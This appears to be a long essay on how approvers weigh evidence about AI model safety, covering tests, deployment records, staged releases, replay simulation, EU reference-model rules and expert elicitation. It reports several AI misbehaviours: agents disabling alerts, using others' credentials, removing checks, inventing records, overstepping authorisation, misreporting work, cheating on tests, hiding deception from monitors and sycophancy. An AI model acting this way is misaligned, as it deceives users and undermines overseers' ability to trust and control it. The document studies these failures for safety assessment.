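Even in existing workplaces, people fail to imagine some of the situations that matter. OpenAI disclosed that a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. A tester could only have written a test for that misunderstanding by thinking of it first. OpenAI now gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to change tasks and environments in search of such failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked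 their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. This widens the search, but only to situations the auditing agents can come up with and build.

When a test report uses words such as "simulated", "proxy" or "benign", the approver should ask what connects the stand-in to the actual harm. If the answer is mostly opinion, the claim rests on expert judgement, regardless of the test scores. The strongest additional evidence is often a hard limit outside the model, such as a permission system that prevents an agent from changing the alert settings.

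### What evaluations are good for

Evaluations are still needed because they are the only way to observe a new model before people use it. They can also compare models reliably even when the absolute scores are wrong. If a test makes every model look twice as careless as it is, the more careless model still scores worse. In OpenAI's December account, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production. Comparisons become unreliable when the models differ in something that affects the test but not real use, such as how easily they recognise the test.

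In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, mainly because of such a comparison. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

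Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways, and Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). The improvement and the failure may be related, since a model that gives up less readily has more chances to exceed its scope or authorisation.

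A regression in tests was enough reason for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company already had a better-behaved model on the market. It didn't need to know how often Astra would overstep in a million real tasks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as "normal course".

### Why failing counts for more than passing

Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have been much harder to justify on test results alone. A single result that counts against approval, such as a successful attack in a test of hacking ability, can refute a claim that the model cannot or will not do something. But a pass could mean that the model is safe, that it recognised the test, or that the testers did not try the situation in which it misbehaves.

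A model can also pass a test because it has learned a behaviour that happens to fit that test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right, but every test with the coin in its usual place would have suggested that it had learned to look for coins.

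How much more a failure counts depends on the test's error rates. Suppose an approver thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance the model is unsafe. The table shows how two different tests would change that estimate:

| Unsafe models that fail | Safe models that fail | Chance the model is unsafe after a failure | Chance the model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
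| 99% | 30% | 45% | 0.4% |

When a test misses many problems but raises few false alarms, a failure nearly settles the matter and a pass barely changes anything. Tests of a model's conduct are usually like this, because they cover so few situations and the model may recognise them. If a test instead misses few problems but raises many false alarms, a pass is very reassuring and a failure leaves the question open. A test that feeds a filter every banned file in a known collection is closer to this second kind, at least for a claim about those files.

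Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the 17 November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more evaluation awareness, so the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for GPT-6 Astra.

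Training can also make a pass weaker evidence. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to find the root cause of its problems and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That is a sensible response to a failed test, but it makes a later pass on similar tests less informative. The approver should ask for results on tests that the people training the model had not seen.

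Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The company had already seen this in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that did well in its tests but flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

### When a failed test misleads

A failed test can also be misleading. A model may fail because the test checks for something that isn't in the instructions, as in SWE-bench Pro, or because it ignores a warning in an artificial setting that it would respect in real work. A model that cheats on a hacking task by copying the solution gets the same score as one that can find the flaw itself, so the approver may add safeguards against an ability the model doesn't have.

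If an approver wrongly refuses a model because of a faulty test, users keep an older model that may be worse at the task, and the developer may spend months training a model to pass that test. Before relying on a failure, the approver should have someone read the transcript and try to reproduce the behaviour in a different setting. Running the test on a model already in use also helps. If that model fails just as often but has a good record on the same behaviour in real work, the test probably exaggerates the problem. Where the failure could mean catastrophic harm, the safeguards should stay in place during these checks.

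The check has to cover passes as well as failures. Suppose the hospital runs 12,600 tests of its summariser and finds 12 apparent omissions, when it can accept only two. A pharmacist reviews the 12 and finds that ten involve allergies that doctors had already ruled out, so the summariser was right to leave them out. With two real omissions, the summariser appears to meet the requirement. But a review of the failures alone could only lower the count. If the original markers missed one omission among the 12,588 summaries they passed, the true count is three and the summariser does not meet the requirement. The hospital therefore needs the pharmacist to check a sample of the passes too, with some planted omissions among them.

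## Using the operating record of earlier models and staged releases

The supplier of the hospital's summariser may have a record of use much larger than any test. For example, other hospitals might have produced two million summaries with it and never reported a missing allergy. This record comes from real notes, and it avoids the risk that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But it could be weaker evidence than a few thousand carefully marked tests, depending on how many of the notes mentioned an allergy, how similar the conditions were to this hospital's, what share of omissions anyone would have noticed, and what the supplier has changed since.

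### What a clean record is worth

Only uses in which the failure could have occurred count as evidence about it. If the failure can occur only in discharge summaries, and half of the two million documents were outpatient letters, only the other one million count. If a chatbot never had the authority to issue refunds, its billion conversations are no evidence about how it would handle them.

The detection rate, the share of real failures that monitoring or review finds, usually matters more. Suppose the summariser omits an allergy with probability *p*, and someone finds and reports each omission with probability *d*. Each summary then leads to a report with probability *pd*, and the chance that *n* summaries produce no report is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. This is the formula for *n* clean tests, with *pd* in place of *p*. The 95% upper bound on *pd* is about 3/*n*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/(*nd*),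 the same as *n* × *d* clean tests would give.

| Detection rate | One million clean uses count as | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 tests | 3 in 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 tests | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 tests | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 tests | 3 in 1,000 |

The hospital wants support for a rate of 1 in 2,000, which takes 6,000 clean tests, so the supplier's record is good enough only if the detection rate was at least 0.6%. The actual rate could be lower, because a doctor who notices a missing allergy will probably add it without reporting the omission. If doctors notice nine omissions in ten and one in 1,000 of those reaches the supplier, the detection rate is 0.09% and the record counts as 900 tests.

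Suppliers seldom know their detection rate, but they can estimate it by planting known omissions and counting how many are reported, or by having a pharmacist check a random sample of old summaries against the notes. If the pharmacist finds 12 omissions in 10,000 summaries and none had been reported, the model was omitting information despite its apparently clean record. If the estimate of *d* is rough, the approver should use the low end of the range.

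The rate also differs between kinds of failure. Customers complain about refunds that are too small but hardly ever about refunds that are too large, so a complaints file can be good evidence about underpayments and nearly worthless as evidence about overpayments. For actions that a model hides from its monitors, *d* may be close to zero, in which case a record with no reported incidents is weak evidence that such actions are rare, however long the record is.

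A record with a few reported failures can be more useful than one with none, because it shows that at least some failures get reported. Zero reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was checking. If only 1% of failures are detected, three reports suggest about 300 failures, which an approver can compare with the limit in the claim.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the conditions differ in a way that matters. If no other hospital scans handwritten charts, two million summaries from other hospitals are not evidence of how well the model will summarize charts on the ward that does.

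### Software that had already flown

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance unit ran software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked on many flights.

One routine in that software aligned the unit before launch. The routine kept running for a while after lift-off because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, although Ariane 5 no longer needed it by then. It converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never grew that large. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times faster, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the unit that had just shut down as flight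 data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

Engineers had known that seven values in the software could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large margin kept those three safe. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

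The detection rate can't explain this failure, since a guidance unit that shuts down in flight is hard to miss. More Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because the overflow had practically no chance of happening on Ariane 4's path and was almost certain on Ariane 5's. Discounting the old record slightly, by counting each flight as half a flight, would still have given the wrong answer. The old record lacked a supporting analysis, and a ground test with Ariane 5's simulated trajectory would have exposed the fault.

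Someone approving a new AI model can do something similar by listing what is new about the model and its use, such as tools, longer tasks or a different group of users, and checking whether the old record contains any cases of each. If it contains none, the approver needs a test, however small. The list will be less complete than a rocket engineer's, because nobody knows all the differences that affect a language model.

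### Reference models in the EU Code

Comparison with an earlier model has a formal role in European rules. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to what the Commission calls a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". These developers must assess "systemic risks", which include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

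A developer can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Both labels apply to one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for manipulation and not for cyberattacks. An earlier model can be the safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.
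- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has its own conditions to meet:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for negligible error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
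- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other grounds to suspect one.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

A developer that meets these conditions does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. It still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

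This is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an assessed model, because outside evaluators would mostly repeat earlier work. A clearly more capable successor will usually fail the benchmark condition.

Under the exemption, a model that was on sale in June 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never had the full assessment, and a year on the market without a catastrophe is poor evidence about the risk of one. The exemption also removes the outsiders who might have found a relevant difference between the new model and the reference, which makes it easier for the developer to say that it knows of none.

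If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. A model may not remain the developer's current version for that long.

### How small steps add up

If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor, risk can drift upward, as described earlier. Ten releases that each increase risk by 10% raise it to 2.6 times its original level.

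Tests will often miss a small rise in the failure rate from one release to the next. If the old model fails once in 1,000 uses and the new one 1.1 times, 10,000 tests of each should produce about 10 and 11 failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the developer would need about 1.3 million tests of each model. If the failure rate grows by the same proportion with every release, comparing the tenth release with the original takes only about 8,800 tests of each, because the difference is much larger. A developer that keeps the original model in working order can therefore detect the accumulated rise with far fewer tests than it would need to detect a single step.

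The Code's allowance for minor gains could permit this kind of drift. Its appendix on reference models does not explicitly prohibit chains of comparisons. The requirement that a reference model have completed the full assessment may prevent some chains, depending on how the AI Office treats models that used the exemption.

OpenAI's own figures show how much the choice of reference matters. Williams and colleagues measured how often four of its models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations, using another model to grade the replies:

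| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |

On hateful content, GPT-5.4's rate is about the same as GPT-5.1's but more than three times GPT-5's. On violent wrongdoing, it does better than all three predecessors. Users and their requests also changed over those months, so differences between the models may not explain all of the changes in the rates. Still, a developer that compared GPT-5.4 only with GPT-5.1 would have missed most of the rise in the hateful content rate since GPT-5.

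Comparing a model with its predecessor is still useful because it helps engineers find which change caused a problem. Comparing it with a fixed reference model and an absolute limit is meant to detect drift across successive models.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Those rates come from a study of a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. It uses the conversations of an old model to forecast how a new one will behave, in five steps:

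1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grading model checks each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies that contain one is the forecast for its rate after release.
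5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, which shows how good the forecast was.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false statements about tool use. All the models were GPT-5 series "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method on 16 June, describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. According to the paper, the team filed its predictions on 6 March, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at its results until the next day, so the final predictions were still blind to the outcome. The forecasts for the earlier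 models were retrospective.

In the most quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's standard tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before. These cases, four of them from GPT-5.4, cover disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the standard tests' six misses concern extremist content. The tests had found none in any of the models, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. If smaller changes count too, the score is 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

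An approver also needs to know how high the rate will be. OpenAI reports that the simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 198 false statements about tools per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 207. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 65, and no one could have predicted the increase from that model's record.

But the earlier model's record predicted surprisingly well overall. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9, and an approver does not know beforehand which rates will change.

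The 92% figure also makes the comparison of forecast rates with the standard tests look more certain than it is. With the March predictions, an advantage as large as the simulation's would arise by chance about 13% of the time. With the April predictions, that probability was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected an error that had made the standard tests look worse than they were. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmation.

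The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate of 11.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real record had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what people asked. Most of the large errors came from the simulation, which had generated replies through different software from the live product. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the software difference, so forecasts for later models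 may be better.

Until a record proves that, an approver can multiply each forecast by about 20 and check whether the claim still holds. The European Commission lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the factors a safety margin should take into account. Deployment Simulation is unusual in producing such a history.

Simulation also deals fairly well with evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was real or a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of two groups of alignment tests. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

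Agents are harder to simulate because they may run hundreds of commands on systems that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI instead used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its own staff. When the simulating model had only basic information, a judge model picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model also had access to the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

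Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and they correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. The hospital is better placed than most outsiders because it can run a new version of the summariser on its own notes from last year's patients before any doctor relies on it.

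### What past traffic cannot contain

A replay will usually miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

The audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is a single case, in which a retrospective audit found the calculator hacking that GPT-5.1 had introduced. The graders also depend on a model's written reasoning to spot some kinds of deception. If later models leave the deception out of their reasoning, the simulated rates will be lower than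 the real ones.

Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model. Someone who stopped using GPT-5.2 because it could not find security flaws left no record of what they would ask a model that can. New tools lead to new requests, and the people most interested in a dangerous new ability may not have been customers. A replay also covers only one reply, so it misses how a user would follow up on the new model's answer, although early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

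The study also left out existing traffic from business accounts, developers who connect to the models through OpenAI's programming interface, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. A person planning a crime has obvious reasons to be in one of those groups. A hospital sending patient records through a business account would also be missing, so the published error rates are weak evidence about its use.

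### Earning new experience in stages

In a staged release, the developer gradually opens a model to more users and uses, deciding at each stage whether to expand access based partly on experience from the earlier stages. The European Commission includes staged release among its examples of safety measures. It mentions limiting access to vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, and initially withholding the model's weights.

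| Stage | What it can reveal | What it mostly cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves in long, real tasks with broad access to tools and systems | How unfamiliar customers will use it, and what attackers will try |
| Limited preview | Failures in other organisations' work, with other tools and data | Determined misuse, very rare failures, harms that take months to appear |
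| Wider access | Attacks, unusual users, failures too rare for the earlier stages | What would have happened without the safeguards; anything that monitoring misses |

Internal use can have the highest detection rate of the three, because the developer can store every action and interview the employee who set the task. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that rare failures may take a long period of observation to detect, and that changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare.

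A release stage is useful only if the developer is willing to halt it. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment, rebuilt the safeguards and turned the observed failures into new adversarial tests. OpenAI reports that versions that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in production. If that holds more widely, operating experience can fix one of the main defects of evaluations, which is that testers have to imagine a failure before they can test for it.

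OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026, so the preview lasted at most 61 days. In a hypothetical preview of that length, 1,000 invited people who each gave a model 20 tasks a day would produce 1.22 million tasks. If 1% of failures were detected, a record with no detected failures would count as about 12,000 tests and support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 4,000. That would be enough to approve a model for many kinds of ordinary work, but far from enough where a harm must not happen even once in a billion uses.

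The detection rate was a particular concern for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated so often in METR's coding tests. A preview can in principle show whether a model also cheats in customers' projects, but unless engineers read a sample of the finished code, a lack of complaints is almost no evidence either way. A model that cheats well produces programs that pass all their checks, so customers have no reason to complain.

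A preview also tests only the version that invited customers receive. The models that broke into Hugging Face lacked their usual guardrails, so good behaviour during a preview by a version with guardrails would not have warned anyone of the attack.

The same arithmetic can set the size of each stage. If a stage ends with the equivalent of *n* clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so a next stage of *m* uses could bring up to 3*m*/*n* failures. A tenfold expansion after a clean stage therefore risks up to 30 failures if detection is perfect, and up to 300 if only 10% of failures are detected, most of which nobody will notice. Doubling the detection rate lowers this limit as much as running the earlier stage for twice as long, and is often cheaper.

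Thirty wrong refunds of £50 may be acceptable if they let the developer release a model faster. But if a harm is unacceptable even once, a stage without incidents cannot justify moving to the next, and the developer needs engineering limits or adversarial testing before it opens the model to anyone who might cause that harm. A clean record among vetted users is hardly evidence about people who would misuse the model, because the developer chose users who were unlikely to do so.

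As access widens, attackers and unusual users arrive, and the developer can no longer question most of the people involved. The developer can detect a larger share of incidents through incident forms, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The European Commission lists all of these as examples. But the developer's filters hide what the model would have answered, so the operating record cannot show how safe the model would be if the filters failed.

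The developer usually decides when to open the next stage, unless a government has the power to delay it. Returning to an earlier stage is harder because customers build products on a model within weeks, and it is impossible once the weights are public.

### Records that age

All of this experience is with a model the developer may soon replace. The traffic Williams and colleagues sampled came from GPT-5 between 7 August and 11 November 2025, from GPT-5.1 between 12 November and 9 December, and from GPT-5.2 starting on 11 December. GPT-5.4 was in use by early March. The pace had not slowed much by November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

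A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of the weekly variation. A year's record under one name can therefore cover several systems, and recent weeks are usually a better guide to its current behaviour.

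With each new version, the approver has to ask again what has changed, as in the Ariane case. OpenAI accepts that evidence that established confidence in one generation "may no longer be sufficient for the next". How much the old record counts depends on the cause of the failure being considered. The record may count almost in full if the old and new models share that cause, but it counts for nothing if the cause is new. A standard discount, such as counting old uses at a tenth of their number, would therefore be wrong in both cases.

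Some parts of a model's operating record still apply after the model is replaced, because they describe the setting in which it was used. Examples are the share of omissions that doctors notice, the number of attacks a public service attracts in a month, and the reliability of the payment system's refund cap. The hospital can reuse such figures for a new version after checking that the new version hasn't changed them. For instance, doctors may read less carefully once the summaries improve.

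Evidence that builds up slowly is also much less useful when models are replaced often. The hospital produces 20,000 summaries in six months. If its doctors notice nine omissions in ten and report one in ten of those, the detection rate is 9%, and the hospital would need about 67,000 summaries without a report to match 6,000 tests that found no omissions. That would take 20 months, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. If a pharmacist checked every summary and caught 90% of the omissions, the hospital would have the same amount of evidence in two months.

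## Expert judgement: how to gather it and when to trust it

When a supplier replaces its model, there is no formula for how much the old version's record applies to the new one. The hospital has to ask people who know the wards and the software, and then decide how much to trust their answers.

### What only judgement can supply

Someone has to judge whether the new model is similar enough to the old one for the old results to apply. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give weak results, as METR's staff did when GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how they scored its cheating.

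Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but the hospital can estimate how many are missing. Suppose two people separately list every way they can think of that the summariser could hurt a patient. One lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's hazards. If that person finds about half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the two people don't tend to miss the same hazards. Two pharmacists with the same training probably do, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. A nurse or a programmer is likely to add more to the list than a third pharmacist.

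### Asking a group of experts

The hospital's hazard analysis assumed that ward doctors notice nine in ten omitted allergies. If the hospital had no audit to support that figure, it could ask five people who know the wards:

1. The organiser words the question so that facts could settle it. "Of 100 omitted allergies, how many will the ward doctor notice?" works better than "Do doctors check carefully?"
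2. Each expert answers alone and in writing, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's view.
3. Each answer is a range with a middle value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the truth is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.
4. The experts also answer questions to which the organiser already knows the answers.
5. The group discusses the reasons, and then each expert revises the estimate alone.
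6. The organiser combines the estimates and keeps the originals, the revisions and the reasons of anyone who still disagrees.

Collecting experts' answers separately matters because people adjust their views towards those of the first or most senior speaker. Five similar estimates given after an open discussion may contain little more information than one.

Ranges show whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If an expert estimates that doctors catch between 60% and 97% of omissions, they could miss from about eight of the 20 permitted omissions to fewer than one. If the hospital would accept one missed omission but not eight, it should pay for an audit before it signs.

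An average can hide a disagreement that the approver needs to know about. Suppose four experts put the chance of a serious failure at 1% and a fifth puts it at 40%. The mean is 8.8%, which none of them estimated. The median is 1%, and would be 1% whatever the fifth expert said. That expert may have misunderstood the question, or may be the only one who has seen the system fail.

### Scoring experts on known answers

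Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a well-known way to use the questions in step 4. An expert's low, middle and high values divide the scale into four parts. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into those parts 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For *N* questions, let *s* be the share of true answers in each part and *p* the expected share. Cooke calculates

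> 2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four parts

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, show a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

Here is how two doctors might do on ten questions drawn from the hospital's past audits:

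| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score (assumed) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of the combined weight, without a cut-off | 92% | 8% |

Half of the true answers fell outside Doctor B's ranges, when only one in ten should have. Doctor B might still sound more expert in a meeting, because those ranges are much narrower.

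Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, checked the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the known-answer questions and tested them on the rest. On a score that combined calibration and information, the weighted estimates beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. They did so because their ranges were narrower; the simple average was better calibrated. An earlier comparison by Robert Clemen (2008) had found no reliable advantage over simple averaging. An approver who has no time to score experts therefore loses something by averaging their estimates, but perhaps not much. Relying on one unscored expert is much riskier, because about seven in ten experts in the same 33 studies had calibration scores below 0.05.

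The known-answer questions have to resemble the real one. For example, OpenAI has measured how often a released model makes false statements about its tools, so it could ask its reviewers to predict that rate. Such questions would show who is good at predicting common failures. But there is no collection of past AI catastrophes to score experts against, so their estimates of very rare harms remain largely unchecked.

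### Engineers and managers at NASA

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission of inquiry and used an appendix to its report to examine how NASA estimated reliability.

He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. The shuttles flew 135 missions and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. If management had been right, the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million.

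Feynman quoted a NASA document's claim that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. An approver can ask the same about a very low failure rate in a safety case, since people can easily mistake a target for an estimate as the figure passes from one document to another.

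Managers also misread the evidence from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings to a third of the depth at which they would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. People could make the same mistake about a model that sometimes evades a monitor without doing any damage.

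The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying at temperatures below those of earlier flights. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Some of the engineers later said they felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An estimate is therefore not reliable just because it came from an engineer rather than a manager. An approver should ask what each expert has seen first-hand and what each stands to lose if the answer is unwelcome, and should see the original estimates as well as a manager's summary.

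### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

The Thiokol engineers could name the part that worried them, a seal, but OpenAI's testers had only an impression of the GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that experienced model designers talk to each new model before launch, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

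The other evidence looked good. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which didn't include a deployment test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said that launching had been "the wrong call".

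The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update was trained with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI looks at the same kind of ratings in its user trials, along with people's preferences and how much they use the model, so a model that had learned to please people would do well whether or not it gave good advice. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written description of good behaviour, so only their evidence did not depend on users liking the answers or on somebody having already written the right test.

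A tester's unease can justify delaying a launch without justifying cancelling it. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers express unease about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. A tester's unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. The update would probably be fine, but a few days' delay to investigate would still be worthwhile. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often its testers worry about updates that turn out well, but a developer could measure this by recording testers' impressions before every launch.

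A vague worry can also lead to a test. A tester who finds a model oddly agreeable could show it the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its answers. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches when qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even if user trials look good.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

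Experts can be fairly good at judging something they can observe and still be wrong about what would have happened without it. METR showed this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

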